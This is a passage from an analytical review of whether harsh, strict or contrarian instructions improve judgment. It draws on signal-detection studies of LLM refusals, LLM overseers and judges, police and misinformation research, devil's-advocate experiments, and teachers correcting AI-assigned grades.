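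Prompt family had some effect on d′, but the effect did not favour severity. Average d′ was highest under the "answer" prompts (2.46) and lowest under the prompts about relying on evidence (2.25) and asking for clarification (2.28). Part of this gap may come from the scoring. Gupta and Tanwisuth counted a clarifying question as a failure to refuse, so a model that responded to a dangerous request by asking what the user meant would have scored a miss. Most other differences between families were not significant, and their direction varied from model to model. The choice of model had a much larger effect on d′ (partial η² = 0.914).

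The small samples for the commercial models don't explain the main result. Among the ten models that responded to all 850 requests, the contrast was sharper, with 0.360 for the criterion and 0.063 for d′. When Gupta and Tanwisuth compared all 13 models on the same 28 requests, the criterion figure was 0.215 and the d′ figure was 0.060. A bigger weakness is that a small model, Llama-3.1-8B, sorted the responses into refusals and other types. A human who checked 105 responses from the commercial models agreed with the final labels on only 72, although most of the disagreements involved responses that offered a safe alternative.

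This evidence is about refusals rather than grading. A refusal is an action as well as a judgment, and a model may recognise that a request is dangerous and comply anyway. Developers also train models heavily on when to refuse, so a prompt may have little left to improve. Finding the error in a long proof takes more work than spotting a request for bomb-making instructions, so a prompt that makes a model do more of that work could matter more for the proof.

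We can still expect that telling a model how readily to say no will mostly change how readily it says no.

### Suspicion without an instruction

A prompt can make a model more severe without asking it to be. Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, studied what happens when an AI system's answer comes with a written account of how carefully the system worked. They had five models act as overseers and accept or reject an assistant's restaurant recommendations. Each of the 19 tasks listed several requirements, such as a low price and good service, along with real customer reviews. The recommended restaurant either met every requirement or broke exactly one, and the reviews always contained the evidence that it did so.

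The researchers gave some overseers no account, some a four-step summary, and some a longer walkthrough that included a claim that each requirement had been checked. The longest version added a specific claim that one requirement had been re-examined, which in the faulty recommendations was the one the restaurant didn't meet. All the accounts came from templates and supported the recommendation whether it was right or wrong, so they contained no information about whether it was right.

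The table shows the combined results for all five overseers in the version of the task where the reviews did not identify the restaurant.

| Account of the work | Faulty recommendations rejected | Correct ones rejected | Accuracy | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99% | 39% | 80% | 2.42 | −0.94 |
| Summary | 99% | 50% | 75% | 2.25 | −1.12 |
| Walkthrough | 100% | 60% | 70% | 2.66 | −1.59 |
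| Walkthrough with extra claim | 100% | 60% | 70% | 2.68 | −1.58 |

The overseers were very ready to reject recommendations even without an account, perhaps partly because their instructions said that the assistant was sometimes wrong and that they should verify its claims. Longer accounts made them reject many more correct recommendations but prevented almost no additional misses, because there were almost none left to prevent. Chen and colleagues calculate that, with equal numbers of right and wrong recommendations, adding the walkthrough would be worthwhile only if a miss did about 15 times as much harm as a false rejection.

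They conclude that the accounts changed the criterion but not discriminability. That is plausible, but the d′ values are weak evidence for it because the faulty recommendations were too easy to spot. When a judge catches every error, z(H) comes from the correction for perfect scores, so it depends on the sample size. It is about 2.9 over the 285 judgments in each pooled row, but only 2.4 over the 57 judgments each model contributed.

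The results for individual models show how much this matters. With the longest account instead of none, Gemma 3 27B rejected 58% of correct recommendations, up from 37%. Its reported criterion fell from −0.61 to −1.29, which implies that d′ rose slightly, from about 1.9 to 2.2. Qwen3-Next-80B went from 58% to 96%, and its criterion fell from −1.29 to −2.05, which implies that d′ dropped from about 2.2 to less than 0.7. However, a true d′ of 3 throughout would have produced the same verdicts, so the drop may not be real. Harder errors would be needed to tell whether Qwen became worse at distinguishing correct recommendations from wrong ones or only more likely to reject both.

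Some models showed little of this effect. Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 rejected 22% and 26% of the correct recommendations without an account, and 30% and 37% with the longest one, a rise too small for the study to distinguish from no trend. In the study by Cai and colleagues, by contrast, plausible explanations made judges more likely to accept answers. The results may differ because the overseers, unlike those judges, had evidence to check each claim against, so a longer account gave them more claims to find unproven. Text that carries no information about whether an answer is right can make a judge either more or less likely to accept it.

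By contrast, giving the overseers more information reduced false rejections, and they still caught nearly all the faulty recommendations. When Chen and colleagues labelled each review with the restaurant it described, false rejections under the longest account fell from 96% to 65% for Qwen, from 58% to 30% for Gemma and from 75% to 54% for MiniMax M2.5. Without labels, about 60% of the explanations for false rejections were that the overseer couldn't tell which restaurant a review was about, and with labels none were. In about half of the remaining false rejections, the overseer treated a recommendation as wrong because no review confirmed that it met a requirement.

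Even when the reviews had labels, longer accounts increased false rejections by those three models. The models' stated confidence was also not always a reliable sign of error. Qwen's average confidence was 94.4 out of 100 when it wrongly rejected a recommendation and 94.9 when it correctly accepted one.

### People made suspicious

Police investigators are a natural human comparison, because their work may teach them to expect guilt. In *He's Guilty!* (Meissner and Kassin, 2002), 44 investigators from Florida and Ontario and 40 students, half of them trained in interrogation techniques, watched eight suspects deny involvement in a crime. Four of the suspects were guilty. All the investigators knew that between a quarter and three-quarters of the suspects were lying.

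Training and experience made people more likely to judge that a suspect was lying, but no better at telling liars from truthful suspects. Meissner and Kassin found the same pattern when they reviewed earlier studies. The police investigators were also more confident than the students. This is only a loose parallel to a harsh prompt, because nobody told the investigators to be suspicious, and police officers differ from students in many other ways.

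The study of prison confessions by Kassin and colleagues also tested an instruction. In its first experiment, investigators believed 65% of the confessions and students 55%, although only half were true. (Investigators who presume guilt will disbelieve denials but believe confessions, because they suspect the person and not every statement.) In a second experiment, the researchers told a new group that exactly half of the confessions were true. The investigators in this group believed 52% of them, about the same as the students, but their accuracy was 48.5%, no better than guessing. Telling investigators the base rate removed their bias but gave them no way to recognise a false confession.

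Research on misinformation offers an even closer parallel to harsh prompting. In a 2020 experiment, Clayton and colleagues gave people a general warning about misleading information on social media (cited in Modirrousta-Galian and Higham, 2023, *Gamified Inoculation Interventions Do Not Improve Discrimination Between True and Fake News*). Like the instruction to "be harsh", the warning encouraged caution without specifying what to be cautious about. It lowered people's belief in both false and true headlines.

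Other interventions try to teach people what to look for. In *Bad News*, a browser game that takes about 15 minutes, players spread fake news using techniques such as impersonation and conspiracy theories. Several studies had found that players rated fake headlines as less reliable afterwards, which the researchers took as evidence that the game worked. Modirrousta-Galian and Higham used ROC curves to reanalyse the data from five papers on *Bad News* and *Go Viral!*, a similar game.

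Players became more distrustful of news in general, by 0.57 standard deviations, compared with 0.16 in groups that played Tetris or no game. Their ability to tell true news from fake improved by 0.17 standard deviations, compared with 0.09 in the other groups, but the difference was not significant. Modirrousta-Galian and Higham add that people might become more distrustful without moving their cut-off, if all news came to look less believable to them. A harsh prompt could likewise either raise a judge model's cut-off or lower its assessment of every item, and its rates of acceptance and rejection would be the same in either case.

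Graham, Skov and colleagues (2023), in *Mixed News about the Bad News Game*, found the same result in new data. They repeated one of the original experiments four times, with 353 Canadian students in total, and included more true tweets. Playing the game lowered belief in false tweets by 0.58 standard deviations and in true tweets by 0.51, and the area under the ROC curve didn't change. If the researchers had looked only at the false tweets, the game would have seemed to work. A test of harsh prompts that contains only bad work would likewise miss any drop in the ratings of good work.

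The largest analysis, however, found that both inoculation games and videos improved discrimination without making people more distrustful overall. Simchon, Zipori and colleagues (2025) combined 33 experiments with 37,025 participants in *A Signal Detection Theory Meta-Analysis of Psychological Inoculation Against Misinformation*. But Stafford points out in *Helping people spot misinformation* that all 33 experiments came from the group that developed the approach. If they share a flaw, such as fake headlines that are unrealistically easy to recognise, adding more of them won't correct it.

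One of the strongest individual results in favour of *Bad News* is also less convincing now. In an experiment with 1,002 people in India, players' discrimination improved by 0.45 standard deviations, but they rated different headlines before and after the game, and the later ones may simply have been easier. In *Re-Examining the Bad News Game*, Seabrooke, Modirrousta-Galian and Higham recruited 150 Indian participants and swapped the two sets of headlines for half of them. They found no significant change in discrimination or bias. Among participants who saw the headlines in the original order, distrust rose but discrimination still didn't improve significantly. The sample was too small to rule out a slight benefit.

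It remains unsettled whether these games make people more perceptive. But the games teach specific techniques, which give players a way to make better use of what they read. If Simchon and colleagues are right, their result supports the idea that people can learn what to look for, but it doesn't show that suspicion alone would have helped. In *Feedback Exercises Boost Discernment of Misinformation for Gamified Inoculation Interventions*, Leder, Schellinger and colleagues tested an addition to the games that fits this reading. As Seabrooke and colleagues summarise one of the experiments with *Bad News*, players who also did feedback exercises improved their discrimination by 0.06 standard deviations, a tiny but statistically significant gain, while those who only played the game did not improve. Distrust also rose less in the group with feedback, by 0.16 standard deviations compared with 0.35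 in the group without it.

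## The view that assigned opposition is weaker than real disagreement

An objection, unlike an instruction to "be harsh", is about the particular piece of work being judged. If someone points out that a budget relies on last year's prices, everyone else has something to check. People appoint a devil's advocate mainly to get objections like this, and researchers have tested the practice on people for about fifty years. They have generally found that an appointed critic is better than no critic. But when psychologists compared appointed critics with people who really disagreed, the appointed critics had less effect.

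If the same is true of language models, objections from a model told to be contrarian will have some value, but less than those from a person who looked at the same work and reached a different conclusion.

The role of devil's advocate comes from the Catholic Church. According to Popular Science's *Does playing devil's advocate do more harm than good?*, Pope Sixtus V created the office of *Advocatus Diaboli* in 1587 to argue against candidates for sainthood and challenge their supposed miracles. Pope John Paul II scaled back the office in 1983, but by then the role had spread to management. In 1972, the psychologist Irving Janis had popularised the term "groupthink" for the way close-knit groups make bad decisions because their members want to agree. He advised leaders to appoint a devil's advocate at important meetings.

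*Angelic Devil's Advocates and the Forms of Adversariality* (Stevens and Cohen, 2020) defines the devil's advocate as "a cooperative arguer who assumes the role of an opponent." The advocate argues against the group to help it decide well, whereas an authentic dissenter thinks the group is wrong.

### Plans, counterplans and critiques

Simko (1992), in *An Empirical Investigation of Dialectical Inquiry in Group Problem-Solving Technologies*, traces the management research to a 1969 field study by Richard Mason, who worked with a company whose top executives had split into two camps. Mason presented both camps' plans and showed that every figure in the company's operating data could support either one. The camps' real disagreement was about assumptions. After watching the debate, the executives wrote a new plan.

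In this method, which became known as dialectical inquiry, people debate a plan and a counterplan that rests on contrary assumptions. Devil's advocacy is simpler, because the critic attacks the plan without offering another. Researchers usually compare these methods with an expert approach, in which people get one recommended plan and no criticism, or with a consensus approach, in which a group talks until it agrees.

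In a typical experiment from 1978, which Simko describes, Richard Cosier and colleagues had 108 business students manage a simulated shop that sold two products. The students set the prices, product mix, advertising and promotions for eight rounds. After the second round, some received an expert's plan, others a plan and a counterplan, and others a plan and a critique of it, while a control group received nothing. The researchers measured decision quality by profit. Students with the critique earned more than those with the plan alone or with the plan and counterplan in all three simulated markets, and more than the control group in two of the three.

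The devil's advocate in this experiment was a written critique. Nobody had to play the role in front of colleagues, and the students didn't debate the critique with anyone. The experiment is therefore fairly similar to a person reading a model's objections. As Simko points out, it is a poor test of dialectical inquiry because it left out the debate.

*Effects of the expert, devil's advocate, and dialectical inquiry methods* (Schwenk and Cosier, 1980) compared the methods on a prediction task. Simko describes what appears to be the same experiment, in which 96 students predicted companies' price/earnings ratios (share price divided by profit per share) from three accounting figures. Each prediction could be checked, so the experiment also measured decision quality. The researchers concluded that a critique encouraged students to examine the assumptions behind the expert's plan without pushing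 them to choose between two contradictory plans. When Schwenk repeated the experiment in 1982, students who received a critique, with or without a counterplan, did better than students who received neither.

Schwenk and Cosier also distinguished an objective devil's advocate from a carping one, who complains and belittles. In the human research, this distinction comes closest to varying harshness itself, since both critics can raise the same points. But Simko treats devil's advocacy as a single condition, so that account doesn't show whether carping helped or hurt.

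Other experiments suggest that the benefit does not come from sharper conflict. In one experiment with 84 MBA students, Cosier's team varied how strongly two sets of predictions disagreed. The students found conflicting advice more helpful than advice that agreed, but their own predictions were not significantly more accurate. People who ask a model for brutal criticism may well feel, similarly, that they learned more than they did.

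In Simko's own experiments, undergraduates, MBA students and managers ran companies in a computerised business game. Groups that used dialectical inquiry did better than consensus groups. Groups that used a modified version, which Simko designed partly to control confrontation, did about equally well, and their members reported significantly less conflict. The benefit therefore doesn't seem to require as much conflict as the original method produced.

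### Groups with an appointed critic

The method also works in groups that talk. Schweiger, Sandberg and Ragan found in 1986 that groups using either devil's advocacy or dialectical inquiry made better strategic decisions than consensus groups. To find out why, Schweiger and Sandberg compared the quality of each group's recommendations and underlying assumptions with what its members could do alone, in *The utilization of individual capabilities in group approaches to strategic decision‐making* (1989). Groups that used either conflict method did significantly better than their average member, but consensus groups didn't.

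It is less clear which conflict method is better. In the 1986 experiment, dialectical inquiry led to better assumptions than devil's advocacy. In *Formalized Dissent and Cognitive Complexity in Group Processes and Performance*, Stone, Sivitanides and Magro found the reverse in a study of 25 groups, although those with a devil's advocate took longer to produce their plans.

In 1990, Charles Schwenk published a meta-analysis of earlier experiments on this subject. A later paper by Valacich and Schwenk, *Devil's advocacy and dialectical inquiry effects*, summarised past research as showing that both methods improve group performance over expert approaches without conflict. Fjermestad's *Structured Conflict Approaches used in Strategic Decision Making* (2019) reviewed 52 studies from five decades. The experiments favoured devil's advocacy, while the case and field studies supported dialectical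 inquiry.

Part of the split may come from weak field evidence. Simko notes that the field studies didn't try to compare dialectical inquiry with other methods. Another explanation is that two camps of executives in Mason's company really disagreed, and the method brought out their reasons. In the laboratory, researchers often gave students a counterplan that nobody in the room believed in. If real disagreement works better than the assigned kind, the move to the laboratory would weaken dialectical inquiry more than devil's advocacy, because a critique can be useful even when its writer has no view of the matter.

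### The same arguments from a believer and a role-player

None of these experiments compared an appointed critic with someone who really disagreed. In Spirituality & Health's *How to Make the Best Decisions* (2018), the psychologist Charlan Nemeth describes running one that did. Each participant considered how much compensation to award in a case and saw three other people's arguments, which the researchers had written in advance. The participant favoured a low award and learned that two of the others agreed.

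In one version of the experiment, the third person, B, agreed with everyone else. In the other two, B argued for a high award, either because this was B's true opinion or because the experimenter had asked B to play devil's advocate. B's arguments were identical in both cases.

Afterwards, participants listed their thoughts about the case. The researchers counted these and separated the participants' own ideas from paraphrases of what they had read. The devil's advocate mostly led people to think of more support for their initial view, while authentic dissent was better at getting them to consider the case in other ways.

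Because the arguments were the same, the result must come from what the participants believed about B, not from role-players arguing badly. In the Behavioral Scientist interview *Stop Playing Devil's Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making*, Nemeth suggests this is because you can't really argue with someone who is pretending. A devil's advocate will go on objecting however good your answer is, so there is little to gain from working out a better one. If a sincere opponent still disagrees after hearing your answer, there may be something wrong with it.

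Perhaps the participants discounted the devil's advocate because they assumed that B privately agreed with them. Nemeth and colleagues tested this in a follow-up published in 2001, which measured the quantity and quality of participants' solutions. It included three kinds of devil's advocate: one who participants knew held the assigned position, one who they knew did not, and one whose beliefs they didn't know. Authentic dissent produced better results than all three.

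The devil's advocate who believed in the assigned position, and whose listeners knew it, still had less effect than a dissenter whom nobody had asked to dissent. So devil's advocacy can't be weaker only because role-players usually lack conviction. Assigning dissent seems to weaken it even when it is sincere.

These two experiments measured thinking and problem-solving, not whether anyone reached the right verdict. Considering more sides of a compensation case probably improves the verdict, but it could also lead a jury to abandon a correct first impression. A better test of accuracy would need a case with a known answer.

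### Disagreement in groups with a decision to make

Before making a decision, groups tend to look for information that supports the option they already prefer. Schulz-Hardt, Jochims and Frey studied this tendency in *Productive conflict in group decision making* (2002), in which 201 employees and managers worked in groups of three. In some groups, all three members had separately chosen the same option beforehand, while in others one member disagreed with the other two. The researchers had some groups of each kind use devil's advocacy, so they could compare it with real disagreement within one experiment.

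Real disagreement did more than devil's advocacy to prevent one-sided searching. Part of the difference came from confidence, presumably because people are less sure of a choice when a colleague has independently made a different one. An appointed critic gives them less reason to doubt their choice, since everyone knows the critic would have objected to any choice.

Nemeth kept the arguments identical, but in this experiment members of a divided group could give their own reasons for their choices. The greater effect of real disagreement could therefore come from better arguments as well as from the listeners' belief that the arguments were sincere.

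In *Group decision making in hidden profile situations*, Schulz-Hardt, Brodbeck and colleagues gave 135 groups of three a hiring decision with four candidates, one of whom was the right choice. They divided the facts so that a group could identify the best candidate only by pooling what each member knew. When all three members started out preferring the same wrong candidate, the group hardly ever found the right one. Disagreement beforehand made groups more likely to succeed. This is the most direct evidence that authentic dissent improves decisions, but the study compared real disagreement with no disagreement and didn't include an appointed critic.

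### The defence of the appointed critic

Michael Roberto and two colleagues tested an appointed devil's advocate on a similar task, a mystery whose clues were scattered among the members of each group. Groups with a devil's advocate performed much better than control groups without one (Roberto, 2012). So an assigned role can improve accuracy on a problem with a definite answer, at least when someone in the group has the missing fact.

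Roberto's team told the advocate to question assumptions, probe lines of thinking and encourage the others to think differently, none of which requires arguing for the opposite conclusion. These instructions are closer to an order to search for faults than to an order to be contrarian, and that may have mattered. In a mystery with scattered clues, asking whether anyone knows where the gardener was could help the group more than arguing that the butler is innocent. The researchers didn't observe the advocates during the experiment, so nobody knows which of their actions helped.

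These results don't really contradict Nemeth's, because an appointed critic can be better than no critic and still worse than a colleague who sincerely disagrees. Roberto and most of the management researchers compared an appointed critic with no critic, while Nemeth compared an appointed critic with a sincere one. A group whose members all agree may not be able to find a real dissenter, and then the comparison with no critic is the one that matters.

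Appointed critics might also work best alongside real disagreement. Greitemeyer, Schulz-Hardt and Frey (2009), in *The effects of authentic and contrived dissent on escalation of commitment*, studied groups of three that repeatedly divided money between two options. Dissent stopped groups from putting more money into a losing choice when they had both a devil's advocate and members with differing preferences. This may be because having a devil's advocate gave a hesitant minority an excuse to speak, but the experiment didn't test this.

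In *The Devil's Advocate's Advocate*, the philosopher Agnes Callard gives a different defence of devil's advocates. Callard argues that some methods for avoiding group bias, such as prediction markets, work by avoiding the thinking that bias affects. But for decisions such as punishing someone or declaring someone a saint, Callard thinks people need to deliberate so that they can fully stand behind the result. On this view, a devil's advocate could be worth having even without making the decision more accurate. That may matter to someone who wants help thinking through a decision, but it doesn't help someone who only wants 500 essays graded correctly.

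### A language model as the devil's advocate

In *Enhancing AI-Assisted Group Decision Making through LLM-Powered Devil's Advocate*, Chiang, Lu and colleagues (2024) had a language model play devil's advocate. They recruited 350 people online, in 120 groups of two or three, to predict whether eight criminal defendants would reoffend within two years. For each defendant, participants read a short profile and made their own predictions. They then saw the prediction of an AI system called RiskComp, discussed the case in a text chat and made a final prediction. The majority's choice became the group's decision.

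The researchers deliberately made RiskComp unreliable by leaving Black defendants with fewer than ten prior offences out of its training data. In the cases chosen for the experiment, it was right about 37.5% of those defendants and 62.5% of the others. Across the mix of cases that each group saw, it was right about 56% of the time, so a group would do slightly better than chance by always following it and slightly worse than chance by never following it. The researchers define appropriate reliance as following RiskComp when it is right and overruling it when it is wrong.

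The devil's advocate was GPT-3.5, a now very outdated OpenAI model, and it came in four styles. It argued against either RiskComp's prediction or the majority's initial view. In each case, it either posted three short critiques at the start and then stopped, or took part in the discussion.

Whenever somebody posted a message, the interactive advocate, which used GPT-3.5, checked whether the message analysed the case and, if so, whether the writer sided with the advocate's target, either RiskComp or the majority. If both were true, it wrote a sentence or two challenging the writer's reasoning. It never checked whether the target was right, so when the target was RiskComp, it argued against the correct answer in more than half of the cases.

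Only one of the four styles, the interactive advocate that argued against RiskComp, made groups significantly more accurate than groups with no advocate. Its effect was 0.135 standard deviations. The standard deviation of a right-or-wrong decision is at most about 50 percentage points, so the gain was at most about 7 percentage points, or roughly half a case in eight.

The evidence for this gain is weak. Its p-value was 0.047, just under the usual limit of 0.05, but the researchers tested four styles, which gave them four chances of finding such a result. The simplest correction for four comparisons would require a p-value below 0.0125.

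The separate results for right and wrong recommendations are also hard to interpret. Chiang and colleagues found that none of the advocates significantly reduced reliance on wrong recommendations compared with the control groups. The advocate that posted three critiques of RiskComp and then went silent seemed, if anything, to make groups follow *correct* recommendations more often (p = 0.062). This doesn't match the threshold shift that induced suspicion tends to cause, which would reduce reliance on RiskComp whether it was right or wrong. Perhaps discussing the objections reassured some groups that RiskComp was right, though this result too could be chance.

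The interactive advocate helped mainly with the defendants that RiskComp had been built to handle. It had no reliable effect for the group left out of RiskComp's training data, where people most needed to overrule the model. Some critiques raised the right issue, such as "Is the RiskComp model biased against Black defendants?" But Chiang and colleagues hadn't told GPT-3.5 anything about the training data, so it had no evidence to back up the question. They suggest that an advocate with that information might do better.

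The two advocates that argued against the majority were the closest to ordinary devil's advocacy, and they had no significant effect on how well groups used RiskComp. The researchers suggest that GPT-3.5's arguments may not have been persuasive enough, or that people became less willing to talk when the objections were aimed at them. Discussions were shorter when the interactive advocate challenged the majority than when it challenged RiskComp.

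People in groups with the advocate that helped most rated their own performance lower than participants with any other advocate or none did. Their discussions were almost 200 words longer than the control groups', but they rated their teammates' contributions as less useful, at 3.8 out of 5 compared with 4.4. People's impressions were a poor guide to whether the criticism had helped, both here and in Cosier's study. These groups became somewhat more accurate but thought they had done badly, while Cosier's MBA students liked conflicting advice that didn't make them more accurate.

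Participants often answered the advocate's questions, and some said its points were interesting. But the advocate also repeated itself and asked about facts that the profiles didn't contain. One participant proposed to "let the devil dance by its own". A current model would probably repeat itself less and argue better. It would still have the problem Nemeth describes if participants knew it had to object. They knew in this experiment because the researchers had told them that a devil's advocate would join the discussion.

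### Teachers who see a harsh grade from an AI

If a model objects to everything, somebody has to decide which objections are right, and that person may treat an AI's harsh judgment differently from a colleague's. Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, tested this with 1,339 teachers in Greece. Each teacher saw a student's exercise scored 5 out of 10 and a list showing which of the student's five answers were correct. The score was always wrong. In the harsh version, the student had four correct answers and deserved an 8, and in the lenient version, the student had one and deserved a 2.

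Half of the teachers read that a colleague had given the score, and the other half read that an AI had. The researchers had chosen the score themselves, and nobody had prompted a model to be harsh. The teachers then gave their own mark, and the researchers measured how far it was from the correct mark. A teacher who kept the score of 5 would be off by 3 points.

| Error in the score | Correct mark | Average error left, colleague's score | Average error left, AI's score |
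|---|---|---|---|
| Too harsh | 8 | 1.38 | 1.58 |
| Too lenient | 2 | 1.93 | 1.81 |

Teachers corrected the harsh score less fully when they thought it came from an AI. Goulas and colleagues estimate that the AI label increased the remaining error by 0.30 points, or 22%, after adjusting for differences between the teachers. The unadjusted difference is 0.20 points, or 14%. The label made no significant difference for the lenient score.

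Calling the grader an AI made teachers correct a harsh score less, but it didn't reduce their correction of a lenient one. Under both labels, teachers left larger errors in the lenient case than in the harsh case because they were too generous to the weak student. The table therefore doesn't support the broader conclusion that teachers catch an AI's lenient mistakes and miss its harsh ones.

Goulas and colleagues suggest that teachers take harshness as a sign of competence, at least in an AI. In their analysis, perceived ability accounts for about 73% of the AI label's effect on harsh scores. But teachers rated the human grader as more able than the AI in both versions, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that the AI label made the grader seem more competent. The teachers also rated the graders' ability after choosing their mark, so some may have been justifying that choice.

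The result still matters for harsh prompts. If a school has a model grade strictly and relies on teachers to correct its mistakes, the mistakes the prompt adds will be unfairly low marks. In this experiment, an AI label made teachers less likely to correct such marks in full. The teachers also had a list of the right and wrong answers. Without one, they might defer to the model even more, or they might trust their own judgment and defer less.

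### What carries over to a model

Unlike an assigned objection, a sincere one is evidence in itself. Suppose 30% of a company's plans are flawed, and an independent reviewer objects to 60% of the flawed plans and 20% of the sound ones. When this reviewer objects, the chance that the plan is flawed rises from 30% to 56%, before anyone has looked at the reasons. When the reviewer doesn't object, the chance falls to 18%. A devil's advocate objects to every plan, so the chance stays at 30% until somebody examines the arguments.

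The same is true of a model with a contrarian instruction. A model that objects without such an instruction is more like the reviewer. Its objection is informative if the model objects to flawed work more often than to sound work, which a user can measure.

The discount Nemeth found is a separate effect because it depends on whether the audience knows the objections are assigned. People who write a contrarian prompt do know, so they may dismiss good objections or just think of more reasons for their original view. Another program that receives the objections without the prompt lacks this information. It might give them more weight, but it could also treat an assigned objection as independent disagreement and reject sound work because of it.

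A real dissenter's conviction is harder to reproduce in a model. Chiang and colleagues hoped a language model could avoid the weakness of human role-players by presenting "genuine opposing viewpoints". But their program prompted GPT-3.5 to attack a particular side, so there was no reason to think the model's own assessment favoured the other side. Nemeth's follow-up also suggests that a model might lose some of its influence over people once they learned it had been told to argue that way, even if its unprompted verdict was negative.

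Giving the dissenter's role to a model largely avoids the social pressure that a person in that role faces. The Decision Lab's *Devil's Advocacy* describes a study in which people who had to play the dissenter felt threats to their self-esteem and sense of belonging. Those threats give a person reason to soften an objection, or to drop it once the group seems annoyed. A model has no position in the group to lose, so it can press an unpopular point for as long as the prompt requires. But in the same study, the targets of dissent felt more threatened than the dissenters did, and the low ratings in the groups that Chiang and colleagues studied suggest that people don't get used to criticism just because it comes from a machine.

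Human dissenters also often know things that the rest of the group doesn't. In the hiring task, a group could find the best candidate only by combining facts that different members held. A model that joins a group of people may bring such knowledge, because it has read things that they haven't. But when a model is asked to argue against its own answer, it has the same training as when it wrote the answer, and usually the same information. The contrarian instruction can prompt it to mention something it left out the first time, but doesn't give it any new facts.

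## Do strict judges grade answers more accurately?

Questions with known answers are the clearest test of harsh prompting, because the prompt doesn't change which answers are correct. If the answer is 25 and a strict judge fails a student who wrote 25, the judge is wrong.

### A strict persona on 64,824 answers

Laddha and colleagues ran the largest such test. Two language models acted as students, and each answered 32,412 questions in maths, science and common sense. Small judge models then decided whether each answer was correct. The judges were given the question, the student's answer and the reference answer, and were instructed to look only at the final answer and ignore the reasoning.

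Five of the judges also did this under six personas, each a short message placed before the grading prompt. The strict one began "You are a highly critical academic reviewer" and told the judge to penalise vagueness, missing steps and incorrect terminology, and to lower the score if uncertain. The lenient one described a supportive teacher who gives partial credit. The judges gave either a one-word verdict or a verdict after reasoning at length, with room for several thousand words. Every combination of judge, persona and format produced 64,824 verdicts, and the table shows the percentage that matched the key.

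| Judge | Quick: no persona | Quick: strict | Quick: lenient | Reasoned: no persona | Reasoned: strict | Reasoned: lenient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 86.8 | 86.7 | 76.6 | 83.7 | 78.3 | 81.3 |
| Phi-4-mini | 88.2 | 86.9 | 86.9 | 87.6 | 75.7 | 86.5 |
| Qwen3-4B | 87.6 | 89.0 | 89.7 | 87.8 | 87.7 | 87.8 |
| Qwen3-14B | 89.5 | 89.4 | 89.4 | 87.9 | 87.8 | 88.0 |
| Phi-4 | 89.6 | 89.8 | 89.3 | 87.2 | 87.3 | 85.9 |

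The strict persona clearly improved accuracy in one of ten comparisons, by 1.5 percentage points for Qwen3-4B when it gave quick verdicts. But all six personas made that judge more accurate, and the lenient one helped more than the strict one, so harshness was not the cause. The comparison condition had no introductory message, so perhaps any message would have helped. Including a neutral message could have tested this.

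The losses were larger. With long reasoning, the strict persona lowered Phi-4-mini's accuracy by 11.9 points and Llama-3.1-8B's by 5.4. Phi-4-mini's accuracy also fell by 1.4 points when it gave quick verdicts. The other six changes were smaller than 0.3 points.

Such small changes don't prove that the judges ignored the persona. Without a persona, 60% to 65% of the best judges' errors in quick verdicts came from accepting wrong answers, and about 68% of all the answers were right. By these figures, Phi-4 rejected about 79% of the wrong answers and 6% of the right ones. That gives a d′ (ability to tell right answers from wrong ones) of 2.4 and a criterion (leniency) of 0.38. For this mix of answers, the most accurate criterion is ln(0.684/0.316) / 2.4, or 0.32. Phi-4 was already almost exactly as lenient as it should have been, so a harsh prompt had next to nothing to correct.

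Accuracy also changes very little near the best threshold. If the strict persona had made Phi-4 reject another 5% of the wrong answers and another 2.5% of the right ones, its accuracy would have fallen by only about 0.1 percentage points.

Phi-4-mini's accuracy fell sharply, but the cause is unclear. Laddha and colleagues attribute the fall to the judge second-guessing right answers. If the persona didn't help it catch more wrong answers, it must have rejected 17 percentage points more of the right ones, which would mean its discriminability fell. But a lower threshold for rejecting answers alone could produce the same accuracy. With d′ unchanged at about 2.2, the judge would have rejected about a third of the right answers and 96% of the wrong ones. It graded worse either way, and telling the two explanations apart would require separate counts of wrongly rejected and wrongly accepted answers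 for each persona, which the study doesn't give.

### Why long reasoning can make strictness worse

Laddha and colleagues suggest that each extra word of reasoning gives the persona another chance to influence the verdict, whereas a one-word answer leaves no room to raise doubts. The strict persona's results fit this explanation. All five judges using it did worse with long reasoning than with quick verdicts, although the difference was tiny for Qwen3-14B and Phi-4.

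The explanation fits personas in general less well. With long reasoning, the gap between the best and worst personas grew for three judges but shrank for the other two. The lenient persona lowered Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy by 10.2 points when the model gave quick verdicts, but by only 2.4 points when it reasoned first.

A more specific explanation is that the strict persona told judges to penalise missing steps, even though the grading prompt told them to ignore the student's reasoning. A judge that can write only one word can do little more than compare the two final answers, but one with thousands of words can go through the solution, find a gap and fail an answer that matches the key. If this is right, the persona reduced accuracy by changing the standard, as the ban on partial credit did in the exam study by Habibullah and colleagues. A persona that was harsh only in tone would have tested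 this, but all six personas told the judge what to reward or penalise.

Long reasoning can also make a judge more lenient. Without a persona, Qwen2.5-3B was 96.0% accurate on a set of altered maths problems when it gave quick verdicts and 85.5% accurate when it reasoned first. Its errors were concentrated on solutions that were partly correct but ended in a wrong answer, because it followed the student's plausible steps to the same conclusion. So a weak judge that reasons for longer may just be more easily swayed by the text it is given, whether that is a persona or a student's mistake.

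### Grading with the answer in view

The judges could see the reference answer, so they mostly had to compare the given answer with it. Harshness might help a judge that would otherwise skim a proof and miss the bad step, but these judges had almost no reasoning to check. The results are therefore weak evidence about judging work without a reference answer, which Laddha and colleagues leave for future research.

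Some of the remaining errors may come from the program that extracted the students' answers and compared them with the key. Nearly a third of the questions came from HellaSwag, a test of common sense. With long reasoning, six judges from two model families all scored between 79.2% and 79.8% on it, although they could see the right option. Laddha and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of common-sense reasoning, but mistakes by the program could also explain why the scores stopped at nearly the same level. If the program marked some right answers as wrong, no prompt could have removed those errors, and Phi-4 was even less lenient than the estimate above suggests.

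The same study tested whether judges do better when they argue. Three judges gave separate verdicts, read each other's reasoning, looked for errors in it and then defended or revised their verdicts, for up to five rounds. The study didn't assign sides, so any disagreement came from the judges' own verdicts.

In all seven main debate set-ups, the judges were less accurate after debating than the best participant alone. Three copies of Qwen3-4B, run with different amounts of randomness, scored 87.0% after debating, compared with 87.8% for one copy. The best team of different models scored 84.5%, about a point above its members' average but 3.3 points below its strongest member. A simple majority vote among three of the best judges scored 89.6%, neither better nor worse than Phi-4 alone.

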